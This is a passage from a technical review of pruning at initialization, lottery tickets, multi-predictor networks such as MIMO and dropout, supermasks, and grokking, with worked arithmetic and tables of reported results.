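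Wang, Zhang and Grosse (2020), in *Picking Winning Tickets Before Training by Preserving Gradient Flow*, objected that the loss of an untrained network is no better than chance, so there is little reason to preserve it. They also found that SNIP tended to delete nearly all of one layer when it removed 99% of the weights, which blocks the signal through the network. Their method, GraSP, tries to preserve gradient flow instead. The score uses the gradient $g$ and the Hessian $H$, a table of how each part of the gradient changes when each weight changes:

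$$s_j = -w_j\,(Hg)_j$$

Deleting weight $j$ changes the gradient flow by about twice this score, and GraSP deletes the weights with the highest scores. A weight of 0.5 with $(Hg)_j = 0.4$ scores −0.2, so deleting it would reduce the flow by about 0.4, and GraSP keeps it.

SynFlow, from Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, uses no data at all. It replaces every weight with its absolute value, feeds in an input made entirely of ones, and adds up the outputs to get a total $R$. The score is

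$$s_j = |w_j|\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial |w_j|}$$

In a simple network, SynFlow scores a weight by multiplying the absolute values of the weights along each input-to-output path that uses it, then adding up the products. If a weight of −0.5 connects an input to a hidden unit whose weights to the outputs are 0.4 and −0.2, its score is 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.2) = 0.3. SynFlow deletes the lowest-scoring weights in 100 small rounds and recalculates the scores after each one.

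Tanaka and colleagues designed the rounds to prevent a method from deleting a whole layer. They proved that for scores of the form weight times slope, the scores in each layer of a simple network add up to the same total. A layer with 100,000 weights therefore has an average score 100 times lower than a layer with 1,000 weights, and a method that ranks all the weights together cuts weights from the large layer first. SNIP and GraSP scores closely followed this pattern in a 19-layer network, so they depend in large part on the size of the layer a weight belongs to.

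### Shuffled masks and redrawn weights

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, compared all three methods with ordinary magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest weights. They applied magnitude pruning both before training, when the sizes are random, and after it. The table shows how many weights each approach could delete before the retrained network became less accurate than the dense one:

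| Network and data | Best method at initialization | Magnitude pruning after training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | no more than random deletion | 73.8% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 59% (SNIP and SynFlow) | 93.1% |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 89.3% (SNIP) | 96.5% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | no more than random deletion | 67.2% |

Random deletion reached 20% on VGG-16 and ResNet-18, so the scores did help there. On ImageNet, SNIP and GraSP each lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 5 points when they removed 80% of the weights.

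Some of the early optimism came from comparisons with a weak dense network. Lee and colleagues reported that a VGG-16 with 97% of its weights deleted reached 92.0% accuracy, slightly better than their dense network's 91.7%. Frankle and colleagues got almost the same accuracy from the pruned network, 92.1%, but their dense network reached 93.6%.

They then ran three controls on each mask. In the first, they shuffled the mask within each layer, so every layer kept the same number of weights but at random positions. In the second, they kept the mask and drew new random starting weights. In the third, they inverted the scores, deleting the weights that the method ranked most important.

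Shuffling and redrawing did not lower the accuracy of any method. Shuffling even improved SynFlow at extreme levels of pruning in two of the networks, because SynFlow tends to delete whole units and shuffling spreads the deletions out. Both controls do make magnitude pruning less accurate when the pruning is done after training. Inverting the scores lowered the accuracy of SNIP, SynFlow and magnitude pruning but made no difference to GraSP, which did just as well when it kept the weights it ranks as worst for gradient flow as when it kept the best.

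Suppose a network has one layer of 1,000 weights and another of 500, and a method keeps 100 in the first and 200 in the second. Specifying exactly which weights to keep takes about 945 bits. If shuffling the mask within each layer does no harm, the only useful part of the mask is the pair of numbers 100 and 200, which takes at most 19 bits. In that case, the method has found a good number of connections for each layer but has not identified particular connections that matter.

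Magnitude pruning at initialization deletes the smallest starting weights. Although those weights are random, this worked about as well as choosing weights with more elaborate scores. It worked because the usual initialization gives wide layers smaller weights, so the method deletes a larger share of the weights in those layers. When Frankle and colleagues gave every layer weights of the same typical size, magnitude pruning did no better than random deletion.

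The scores can work later in training. Frankle and colleagues trained the networks for a while, applied each method, and then trained the remaining weights for a full schedule. SNIP, SynFlow and magnitude pruning gave higher accuracy the later they were applied, and the controls began to reduce it. Random deletion gave the same accuracy at every stage, so the improvement did not come just from pruning a better-trained network.

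They also compared these masks with rewound tickets, whose masks come from the end of training. For ResNet-20, magnitude pruning needed weights from step 25,000, about 40% of the way through training, to match a ticket rewound to step 1,000. The other two networks showed similar delays. So a good sparse subnetwork existed at step 1,000, but pruning by weight magnitude at that step did not find it.

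### Random tickets

Su, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, reached the same conclusion independently and tested whether the methods use the training data. They gave SNIP, GraSP and the original lottery ticket recipe a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, with random labels and scrambled pixels, then trained networks with the resulting masks on the real data. These networks were as accurate as those with masks from the real data. Shuffling the masks within each layer did not reduce accuracy either.

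The lottery ticket recipe failed this check, which is especially surprising because its mask comes from a fully trained network. But Su and colleagues reset the weights to initialization in large networks trained with a high learning rate, a setting where earlier work had already found that the original starting weights make no difference.

If only the number of weights in each layer matters, a researcher can set those numbers with a formula. Su and colleagues noticed that the three methods keep a smaller share of the weights in deeper layers. For a residual network with $L$ layers, they made the share kept in layer $l$ proportional to $(L-l+1)^2 + (L-l+1)$, with a fixed share of 30% for the last layer. In a 32-layer network, layer 16 then keeps about 3.4 times as large a share as layer 24. They chose the weights within each layer at random and called the result "random tickets". These are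 the CIFAR-10 results for a 32-layer residual network whose dense version scored 94.6%:

| How the weights were chosen | 90% deleted | 95% deleted | 98% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery ticket recipe, pruned in one go | 92.6% | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| SNIP | 92.8% | 91.2% | 87.9% |
| GraSP | 92.8% | 91.8% | 89.2% |
| Random ticket | 93.0% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| Pruned after training, trained weights kept | 94.1% | 93.0% | 90.8% |

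The checks did lower the accuracy of the method in the last row, which deletes the smallest weights of a trained network and retrains the rest from their trained values. With 90% of the weights deleted, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 93.0% when the pruning stage used only half of the training images, and to 92.4% when Su and colleagues shuffled the remaining weights among the remaining connections.

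### The information barrier

Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, offer a theoretical reason for these failures. They treat the mask as something the network has learned. A mask that depends on the training data stores information about those data, just as trained weights do, so a count of the remaining weights understates how much the network can store. They define an effective parameter count, which leaving out logarithmic factors is

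$$p_{\text{eff}} \approx I(m; D) + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert m \rVert_1$$

The first term is the mutual information between the mask $m$ and the training data $D$, which is how many bits of information the data provide about which mask the method will choose. It is zero for SynFlow, which never uses the data. The second term is the average number of weights that the mask keeps.

If a mask keeps 50,000 of a network's one million weights, specifying which ones takes about 286,000 bits. A mask that depended entirely on the data could therefore raise the effective parameter count from 50,000 to about 336,000. If the mask ignores the data, the count stays at 50,000, no better than that of a network built with 50,000 weights.

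The theorem extends an earlier result called the law of robustness. Suppose a network fits noisy training data so closely that its error is below the noise level by some amount $\epsilon$, which means it has memorized some of the noise. With $n$ examples of $d$ numbers each, and under certain assumptions about how the inputs are distributed, the network's Lipschitz constant has a lower limit:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \epsilon\,\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p_{\text{eff}}}}$$

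A network's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. Cutting the effective parameter count by a factor of 100 raises the lower limit on this constant tenfold. A network with few effective parameters can still memorize the data, but only with a function that changes sharply between nearby inputs, which probably generalizes badly.

Kumar and colleagues could measure mutual information directly only in a tiny network, so they also used indirect measures. When small networks were trained on noisy data, subnetworks from iterative magnitude pruning memorized more examples than subnetworks of the same size that SNIP, GraSP or SynFlow chose at initialization. They also tracked how closely a network's outputs followed the noise in its training labels. This rose during training, fell at each pruning step, and rose again with further training. Adding enough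 noise to the gradients removed the effect, which suggests that the gradients carry the information.

This account explains how tickets can exist even though scores that take little compute fail to identify them. One could find a ticket without training the dense network by testing every possible subnetwork on the data and keeping the best, but the search would put information about the data into the mask.

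The theorem has limits, which Kumar and colleagues mostly acknowledge. Its condition is necessary but not sufficient, so a mask can meet it with useless information and leave a network that trains badly. The theorem also applies only to networks that memorize noise, which excludes large language models that see most of their training text once. Kumar and colleagues suggest that finding tickets may require training the full network, but the theorem sets no minimum on computing time. A method could in principle get the information by searching for a mask while the weights stay frozen.

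### Progress since 2020

*Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* takes this approach. It attributes the earlier failures partly to scoring each weight separately. Suppose two connections carry the same signal into a unit with weights 1 and −1. Deleting either one changes the unit's input, so both can get high scores, even though deleting both leaves the input the same. In a test on an untrained VGG-16, SNIP and GraSP rarely beat simple magnitude pruning even on the quantities they were designed to preserve.

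Concrete Ticket Search instead learns a probability of keeping each weight, much as Zhou and colleagues did. Its best version looks for a subnetwork whose outputs match those of the dense network. The table shows results for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with only 1.44% of the weights left. Gem-Miner is an improved method related to edge-popup. The compute figure includes both the search and the final training.

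| Method | Accuracy | Cost in epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative pruning with rewinding | 80.9% | 3,058 |
| Concrete Ticket Search | 80.3% | 320 |
| Concrete Ticket Search, short version | 79.0% | 180 |
| Gem-Miner | 77.9% | 320 |
| SynFlow | 70.2% | 161 |
| SNIP | 67.7% | 160 |
| GraSP | 62.6% | 160 |
| Edge-popup, then weight training | 10.0% | 320 |

At this level of pruning, the search is nearly as accurate as rewinding and takes about a tenth of the computation. With 99.3% of the weights deleted, it reaches 74.0% accuracy, against 68.3% for rewinding. But a dense ResNet-20 reaches about 92%, far more than any of these subnetworks. Like rewinding, the search starts from weights that have already trained for 7.5 epochs.

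A separate version does search the random starting weights. Its masks lose accuracy when shuffled, inverted or given new weights, so unlike the masks from SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow, they depend on particular connections. This is the best evidence that an untrained network contains specific connections worth choosing, though finding them took a long search guided by labeled examples.

Pruning before training has not become a standard way to save computing time. Some researchers instead prune during training, as in *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning* (2026). *One Loop, Two Gains* (September 2026) still describes iterative magnitude pruning as the main way to find winning tickets. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) accept that tickets are widespread but say there has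 been limited progress in finding them before training. They add that modern hardware may benefit little from deleting scattered weights.

In *Jonathan Frankle* (2023), an interview on The Gradient Podcast, Frankle said, "I really don't think people should be working on lottery tickets". He meant that they were no longer the most interesting problem. He was not withdrawing the hypothesis, and he said the original paper still had lessons for how to do science.

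### What the failed scores rule out

SNIP scores each weight by how much it affects the loss on real examples. If an untrained network contained a complete solution in its own separate set of weights, and that solution already affected the output, SNIP would have a fair chance of selecting those weights. Shuffling the mask should then break up the solution and lower the accuracy. Shuffling did not lower the accuracy, so these scores did not identify such a solution in networks of the size that Frankle and colleagues tested.

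This is evidence against easily recognized candidates, but it is much weaker evidence against candidates in general. A solution spread over thousands of weights could have a large effect even if no single weight stands out. The rewound tickets at step 1,000 and the supermasks of random networks both exist, yet weight-by-weight scores fail to find them. The proofs about random networks lead us to expect this, because they apply equally to every small task.

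The comparison with a Bayesian mixture, though, depends on whether solutions are recognizable before training, because the hypotheses in a mixture make their own predictions from the start. Nothing in these experiments does that at initialization. Networks trained from different shuffled masks may well reach different solutions, but nobody has compared their predictions. Each is also a separate training run, and almost any random mask with the right number of weights per layer does equally well. Their success therefore shows that many sparse networks can learn a task, but not that the untrained network had already begun to solve it.

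## Networks trained to hold several independent predictors

Some researchers deliberately design a network to contain more than one solution, which was not the case for the networks in the previous sections. They usually do this to get the accuracy of an ensemble without training and running several networks. Their results show how solutions coexist in a network designed to hold them, and what this requires.

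### One network with several inputs and outputs

Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues (2020), in *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction*, reasoned from pruning results that a network able to lose 70% to 80% of its connections and stay accurate should have room for three or four subnetworks at once. Their multi-input multi-output network, or MIMO, takes $M$ pictures at the same time and has $M$ sets of outputs, one for each picture. The hidden layers are unchanged. In a network of 36 million weights, the extra inputs and outputs increase the count by only 0.03%.

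Training draws the $M$ pictures independently and adds up the errors of all $M$ outputs. Leaving out the usual penalty on large weights, the loss is

$$L = \sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p_\theta(y_m \mid x_1, \dots, x_M)$$

Suppose $M$ is 2, and the first picture shows a cat and the second a truck. The truck carries no information about the label of the first picture, so any effect it has on the first output is noise, and training reduces that effect. Training likewise reduces the cat's effect on the second output. After training, the researcher feeds one new picture into both inputs and averages the two outputs.

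To check that the subnetworks had separated, Havasi and colleagues measured how much each hidden unit reacts to each input. For a unit with incoming signal $a$ and two pictures $x_1$ and $x_2$, the reaction to the first picture is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x_2}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{x_1}\, a(x_1, x_2)\big]$$

The measure is how much a unit's signal varies when the first picture changes and the second stays fixed, averaged over choices of the second. In a 28-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, almost every unit responded to one picture and hardly at all to the other. The pattern was the same with three inputs. The paper concludes that the subnetworks are separate winning tickets inside one network, although they were not cut out and retrained, which is how Frankle and Carbin defined a ticket.

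They also compared predictions. As a control, they trained a network with three sets of outputs but a single shared input. Its three predictors gave the same answer on nearly every test picture, because all of them relied on the same features. The MIMO predictors disagreed about as often as separately trained networks do. (They show this in a chart and print no figures.) These are the accuracies:

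| Model | Predictors | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 1 | 96.0% | 79.8% | 76.1% |
| One input, several outputs | 3 | 95.9% | 79.5% | 76.6% |
| MIMO | 3 (2 on ImageNet) | 96.4% | 82.0% | 77.5% |
| Ensemble of separate networks | 4 | 96.6% | 82.7% | 77.5% |

On CIFAR-100, MIMO gets about three quarters of the ensemble's accuracy gain and classifies an image in a quarter of the time. But when Havasi and colleagues added blur, frost and similar effects to CIFAR-10, MIMO scored 76.6%, the same as the single-input control, while the ensemble scored 77.9%. The ImageNet comparison somewhat favors MIMO, because it trained for 150 epochs and the ensemble's members for 90.

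A network has room for only a few such predictors. As $M$ grew, each predictor became less accurate, and the combined accuracy peaked at between two and four predictors. ResNet-50 did not have the capacity for even two independent predictors on ImageNet. For the result in the table, Havasi and colleagues gave both inputs the same picture 60% of the time during training, which let the two subnetworks share features. The ImageNet model's two predictors are therefore only partly independent. Pruning removed 70% of ResNet-50's weights without reducing its accuracy, so the number of spare weights overstates how many solutions will fit.

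MIMO passes more of the four tests than anything in the earlier sections. Its predictors disagree, and each contributes to the running network's output. Because nearly every unit serves only one predictor, a researcher could probably disable one predictor and leave the others working, though Havasi and colleagues do not report trying this. MIMO falls short on shares, because each predictor gets exactly $1/M$ of the vote, however well it predicts.

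Havasi and colleagues point out that MIMO training is the same as ordinary training on a harder task, in which each example combines $M$ unrelated inputs and the network must predict a label for each. A network that does this well almost has to hold $M$ solutions. Ordinary training presents one input at a time, and the single-input control suggests that adding outputs is not enough to make a network learn several ways of predicting the label.

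### What happens when the predictors share too much

Later designs also tend to collapse into one solution. In BatchEnsemble (2020), all members share one weight matrix $W$, and each member multiplies every entry by two numbers of its own, one for the entry's row and one for its column. In a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, each member then needs 2,000 additional parameters instead of a million.

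Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, compared BatchEnsemble with a real ensemble on CIFAR-10. A single 18-layer network scored 94.1%, BatchEnsemble 93.8% and the ensemble 95.2%. The divergence between members' predicted probabilities was 0.002 for BatchEnsemble and 0.037 for the ensemble. In a small network trained on MNIST, the four BatchEnsemble members almost never disagreed, even on distorted digits, and their weights were nearly identical. The method's inventors had reported better results, which Zamyatin and colleagues attributed mostly to larger networks and longer training.

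In *TabM*, Gorishniy, Kotelnikov and Babenko (2024) trained many small networks at once with most of their weights shared, and the combination outperformed a traditional ensemble on tabular data. This gain in accuracy does not by itself show that the members hold different solutions, because sharing weights also limits overfitting.

In *Virtual neural networks*, Hurtik, Vajgl and colleagues (2026) build networks that share whole blocks of layers. They cut a few "physical" networks into blocks and assemble "virtual" networks by picking each block at random from one of them. Two physical networks of eight blocks each allow 256 combinations. Training only the averaged answer was slow and gave poor results, so they had to add a separate loss for every virtual network. Even then, the virtual networks disagreed with each other less than the members of a standard ensemble, although their combined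 accuracy was higher.

Pruning with different data also helps keep ensemble members distinct. *Two is Better than One* (2025) describes ensembles of pruned networks in which each member is pruned using its own part of the training set. Accuracy fell when all members used the same data, but those ensembles also had fewer members, so the two causes are hard to separate.

### Dropout as an average over subnetworks

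Dropout, which is widely used, trains far more subnetworks than any of these designs. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) switched off each hidden unit with probability one half for each training example. Each example therefore trained a different subnetwork, and all the subnetworks shared weights. A network with $N$ hidden units has $2^N$ such subnetworks. After training, they switched every unit on and halved its outgoing weights, because twice as many units were now active. On MNIST, dropout reduced a standard network's errors on 10,000 digits from 160 to about 130, and to about 110 when they also dropped some of the pixels.

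The halved network equals an average over the subnetworks in some cases, and the algebra is short. Take one hidden layer whose units output $h_1, \dots, h_N$. With a mask $\mu$ of zeros and ones, the score for class $c$ is

$$s_c(\mu) = b_c + \sum_i \mu_i\, h_i\, w_{ic}$$

where $w_{ic}$ is the weight from unit $i$ to class $c$ and $b_c$ is a constant. Each $\mu_i$ is 1 in half of the masks, so the average score over all $2^N$ masks is $b_c + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i h_i w_{ic}$. That is exactly the score of the halved network. If the network's output is the score itself, as when it predicts a number, the halved network is the ordinary average of all the subnetworks.

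A classifier usually turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax, $p_c = e^{s_c} / \sum_k e^{s_k}$, so $\log p_c$ is $s_c$ minus a term that is the same for every class. Averaging these logarithms over the masks therefore gives the halved network's score minus a constant. Averaging logarithms amounts to taking a geometric mean, so the halved network's probabilities are exactly the geometric mean of the subnetworks' probabilities, rescaled to sum to one.

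A geometric mean differs from the arithmetic mean used in a Bayesian mixture. Suppose there are two classes and two hidden units. One unit adds 2 to the first class's score and the other adds 4, while the second class always scores 0.

| Units switched on | Score | Probability of the first class |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 50.0% |
| First only | 2 | 88.1% |
| Second only | 4 | 98.2% |
| Both | 6 | 99.8% |
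| Ordinary average of the four | | 84.0% |
| Halved network | 3 | 95.3% |

An equally weighted Bayesian mixture of the four subnetworks would output 84%, while the halved network outputs 95%. So even where the equality is exact, the full network combines its subnetworks differently from the mixture in the first section.

With more layers the equality can fail, because ReLU units are nonlinear. On the inputs (3, 2), the four subnetworks of the unit with weights 1 and −1 again output 1, 3, 0 and 0, which average to 1, but the unit with halved weights outputs 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. If both weights were 1, the subnetworks would output 5, 3, 2 and 0, and both the average and the output with halved weights would be 2.5. They agree in this case because no mask makes the weighted sum negative. *Maxout Networks* (2013) states that the equality holds in a deep network if every layer behaves linearly over all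 the inputs that the different masks can send it.

The approximation is nonetheless good in practice. Warde-Farley, Goodfellow and colleagues (2013) tested it in *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks*, using networks with two hidden layers of ten ReLU units, small enough to run all $2^{20}$ (about a million) subnetworks. They trained 50 networks on each of seven two-way classification tasks. The error of the halved network did not differ significantly from that of the true geometric mean on any task. Replacing the geometric mean with an ordinary average changed the error by at most 0.75 percentage points.

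It is unclear whether the subnetworks in a dropout network amount to separate solutions. Warde-Farley and colleagues note that the vast majority are never trained directly and work because they share weights with subnetworks that are. Two random subnetworks have about half of their units in common. To test how much this sharing matters, they trained 360 networks on MNIST, each with its own weights and one fixed dropout mask. The 360 networks together had an error rate of 1.66%, compared with 1.06% for one network trained with dropout. They had tuned the settings for dropout, which put the separate networks at a disadvantage, but the result suggests that dropout helps largely by making each unit useful with many different combinations of other units.

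Dropout training pushes the subnetworks toward agreement. Deleting any one of them does little harm, but only because others compute nearly the same thing. Hinton and colleagues contrast dropout with Bayesian averaging because dropout weights all the models equally. Ordinary training uses no random masks, so there is no reason to expect that halving the weights of the resulting network would average anything meaningful.

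### Supermasks in superposition

*Supermasks in Superposition* (Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) presents a system that, unlike MIMO and dropout, selects which predictor to use. It keeps one network's random weights fixed and stores a separate supermask for each task, found by a method similar to edge-popup. Because the weights never change, learning a new task cannot degrade performance on earlier ones.

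"Supermasks in Superposition" split ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 100 tasks of ten classes each and learned a mask for each task that selects a subnetwork of one fixed, randomly weighted network. When the task was given along with the picture, the masks averaged 89.6% accuracy and took up 195 megabytes. Separate networks trained for each task averaged 92.6% and together took up 10.2 gigabytes.

The harder case is a picture from an unknown task. The system then gives each of its $k$ masks a weight $\alpha_i$, which starts at $1/k$, and runs the network with the blended mask:

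$$p(\alpha) = f\Big(x;\ \big(\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i m_i\big) \odot \theta\Big)$$

The system then calculates the entropy of the output, which is zero when all the probability is on one class and highest when the probability is spread evenly. The right mask should give a confident answer, so the system uses a single calculation across all the masks to find which coefficient $\alpha_i$ would lower the entropy fastest if increased slightly. It then uses the corresponding mask.

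Wortsman and colleagues tested this on up to 2,500 versions of MNIST, each with its pixels scrambled in a different fixed way. After learning 250 versions, the system chose the right digit and the right version 94.9% of the time. It could also learn without being told when the task changed. If no mask stood out, it treated the data as a new task and started a new mask.

Wortsman and colleagues describe $\alpha_i$ as the "belief" that mask $i$ is the correct one. Like the weights of hypotheses, the $\alpha_i$ add up to one and change with each input. But the system blends the masks themselves, while a mixture would blend their predictions. For the ReLU unit in the dropout example, the two masks that keep a single weight give 3 and 0, so an equal mixture would output 1.5. Blending the two masks equally halves both of the unit's weights, and the output is 0.5.

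The weights also depend on confidence rather than accuracy, as Bayesian weights do. The system has no labels when it chooses a mask, so it can choose one that is confidently wrong. Wortsman and colleagues found that this happens on harder and less uniform problems, because networks are overconfident on the wrong task. *Open-World Continual Learning* (2023) reports one remedy, which is to train each mask to also recognize inputs from outside its task.

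A researcher can delete one solution from this system without affecting the others, because each mask is a separate file. This separation also limits what we can learn from the system about ordinary networks. The masks are stored outside the network, each is trained on its own labeled task, and the network's unmasked output isn't used. *Routing the Lottery* (2026) comes closer to normal training by learning masks for different classes or clusters of data over one shared set of weights, but someone still has to divide up the data first.

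### Weights that follow evidence

The remaining requirement is that a predictor's share rises and falls with its success. Lyle, Schut and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection*, asked whether gradient descent adjusts the shares this way by itself when it learns to combine several models.

The Bayesian yardstick is the evidence for a model, the probability it gave to the whole dataset before seeing it. The evidence can be built up one example at a time:

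$$\log P(D \mid \mathcal{M}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(D_i \mid D_1, \dots, D_{i-1}, \mathcal{M})$$

In the lamp example, hypothesis B had evidence $0.9^5 = 0.590$ after five lightings. A third model that starts with no information about the lamp's rate and learns it would give the five lightings probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6, which multiply to 1/6, or 0.167. A model that learned faster would have higher evidence. Lyle and colleagues therefore interpret the evidence as a measure of training speed, measured by the area under the curve of losses on examples the model has not yet seen.

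They then used linear regression to combine the predictions of several models, where each prediction for example $i$ comes from a model trained only on the earlier examples. They proved that the model with the highest lower bound on the log evidence gets the largest weight if all the models' predictions line up with the right answers to the same degree and their errors are unrelated to each other.

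The proof rests on how the squared error splits up. Write $a$ for the shared degree of alignment and $\sigma_i^2$ for the size of model $i$'s errors. The total error is

$$\lVert y \rVert^2 \Big(1 - a\sum_i w_i\Big)^2 + \sum_i \sigma_i^2\, w_i^2$$

The first term depends only on the sum of the weights. For any given sum, the second term is smallest when each $w_i$ is proportional to $1/\sigma_i^2$, so the most accurate model gets the most weight.

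The regression ranks models in the same order as a Bayesian mixture would, but it weights them differently. Suppose one model has an average squared error of 1 per example and another has 2. The regression weights them 2 to 1, regardless of the number of examples. A Bayesian mixture that started with equal weights and assumed errors with a standard deviation of 1 would favor the first model by about 148 to 1 after ten examples, and the ratio would keep growing. The regression gives the weaker model some weight because averaging independent errors partly cancels them.

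The condition on errors also matters because, as Lyle and colleagues acknowledge, models with large complementary biases can break the result. For example, one model might always be 5 too high, another always 5 too low, and a third off by about 1 in random directions. Because the two large errors cancel, regression gives half the weight to each of the first two models and none to the third, even though the third has by far the highest evidence.

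In three tests with linear models, the regression gave the most weight to the model with the highest evidence. It did not do so reliably when the predictions came from models that had already seen all the data, or none of it. This is an obstacle to extending the result to ordinary networks, where the last layer trains repeatedly on the same examples as the layers that feed it.

Their evidence for deep networks is limited, and they call it preliminary. In one experiment, they trained several networks of different designs on FashionMNIST together with a layer that combined their outputs. This layer gave larger weights to networks with lower test loss. The other experiment used a single network with two hidden layers of 200 units. For each class of clothing, they sorted the units of the second layer by the size of their weight to that class, divided them into groups of ten, and trained a small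 classifier on each group's outputs. Groups with larger weights predicted the class better over the course of training. The same trend appeared on CIFAR-10.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing evidence-weighted parts within an ordinary network. But ten units that share a first layer with 190 others are features, not complete solutions, and they needed an extra classifier to make predictions. The cause may also run the other way, because the training signal that reaches a unit is proportional to its outgoing weight, so a unit that happens to have a large weight for a class learns more about that class. Neither experiment can distinguish this effect from selection.

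Recent work on larger models shows that subnetworks are hard to weight well even when they exist by design. *ShellElastic* (2026) trains nested subnetworks together, each containing the narrower ones, to predict the next token of a sequence. A weighted average of their predictions did 0.012 nats worse than the largest subnetwork alone, giving the correct token about 1% less probability. An average that favored whichever subnetworks had given the correct token the most probability did 0.14 nats better, giving it about 15% more probability. This second average resembles a Bayesian update, but it uses the answer it is trying to predict. The subnetworks therefore differ in useful ways, but the study reports that picking the better one for each token without knowing the answer is hard, and their weights do not yet track which one will be right.

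## Subnetworks that compete during training on small algorithmic tasks

In MIMO and the supermask systems, researchers designed the network or its training to hold several predictors. Some small tasks seem to produce two solutions in one ordinary network without such design. A network trained on one of these tasks fits its training examples early but does no better than chance on new ones for a long time. After much more training on the same examples, it gets the new ones right. Power and colleagues reported this in 2022 and called it grokking. Their networks learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around, so that 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock.

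Before and after the change, the network fits the training data about equally well but makes very different predictions on other inputs, so the two solutions pass the first test. It is harder to establish whether both were ever active at the same time and what determined which one prevailed.

### From a dense subnetwork to a sparse one

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, studied grokking on the sparse parity task. Each input is a list of 40 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of three of them, always at the same hidden positions. If those three are −1, 1 and −1, the answer is 1, whatever the other 37 are. The network had one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units and learned from 1,000 examples.

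The network's 1,000 training examples were far more than the task requires. There are 9,880 ways to choose three positions out of 40, and a wrong choice has a one-in-two chance of matching each example, so 20 examples almost always rule out every choice but the right one. Yet the network still did no better than chance on new inputs long after it had fit the training examples.

Merrill and colleagues trained the network with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. To find the part that determined its predictions, they deleted hidden units in order of the size of their incoming weights, smallest first, for as long as the remaining units gave the same answers as the full network. The remaining "active subnetwork" shrank by orders of magnitude when accuracy on new inputs jumped, and ended with 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 units in five runs.

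Those sizes suggest what the units compute. Three numbers that are each 1 or −1 can form eight patterns, and eight ReLU units can detect one pattern each. The output then adds the activations of the units whose pattern has the answer 1 and subtracts the others. Merrill and colleagues also worked out a version with six units, and suspect their networks learned something like one of these two solutions. A four-unit version exists, but it did not appear in any run. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) reports about seven active units in its best sparse parity runs.

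Merrill and colleagues then traced these few units back through training and found that, until shortly before the transition, their weights were about as large on average as those of the other units. These weights then grew rapidly, while those of most other units shrank toward zero. At the same time, the sparse group alone came to reproduce the full network's predictions on new inputs, and the remaining units became worse at reproducing them.

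This is better evidence for two solutions in one network than any winning ticket provides, because two largely separate groups of units determined the running network's output at different times. It is weaker evidence that both groups did so at the same time. After the transition the full network generalizes, so the remaining units would agree with it less on new inputs even if they still fit every training example. Measuring their accuracy on the training examples would show whether the old solution was still there. Most of their weights had shrunk to nearly zero, so the new solution had probably replaced the old one.

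The experiment also does not show that the sparse solution was present from the start. Any six units that end up holding a solution were already in the network at initialization, and these six did not stand out until just before the transition.

The labels "memorizing" and "generalizing" also oversimplify slightly. In a second experiment, with transformers, Merrill and colleagues found that a network learning modular addition beat chance on new inputs well before it grokked. Its accuracy matched the share of test pairs that appeared in the training set with the two numbers swapped, so it had apparently learned that 3 + 5 equals 5 + 3. With division, where swapping the numbers changes the answer, early accuracy was near zero.

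The generalizing solution does not have to be sparse either. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 31 and measured how evenly the first hidden layer's outgoing weights were spread over its 256 units. Standard training left the equivalent of 154 units in use. Rescaling the gradients so that every unit received a training signal of the same size raised this to 254. Both networks used the same algorithm, with test accuracies of 99.8% and 97.6% respectively. The rescaling also spread out the solution to sparse parity. The number of active units therefore depends partly on the training rule.

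### Frequencies in modular addition

In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) make the bolder claim that a network contains many solutions at initialization that compete during training. They trained networks to add modulo 59. Each number from 0 to 58 had an embedding, a list of 128 trainable values that began at random, and two hidden layers computed the answer from a pair of embeddings.

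Networks that learn this task well arrange the numbers around circles, so that adding two numbers becomes adding two angles. The circle of frequency $k$ puts the number $t$ at $kt/59$ of a full turn. At frequency 1 the numbers go around once in order, and at frequency 2 they go around twice. There are 29 circles, and a random embedding contains a weak trace of each. Ding and colleagues measured the strength of each trace, which they call its signal, throughout training. Three to five frequencies usually ended with a strong signal, and the signals of the rest fell to almost zero.

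A strong initial signal helped a frequency survive. Across ten random embeddings, each trained 50 times, the correlation between a frequency's initial signal and its survival rate was 0.85. When Ding and colleagues raised one frequency's initial signal far above the others, it survived nearly every time, and when they lowered it far below, it rarely did. A frequency was also more likely to survive if its signal grew quickly, or shrank slowly, in the first few steps. A straight line drawn through a plot of both measures separated survivors from the rest with 83.8% accuracy. However, only three to five of the 29 frequencies survive, so if the test did not balance the two groups, always guessing "disappears" would be right 83% to 90% of the time. The experiment that changed the initial signals is much stronger evidence.

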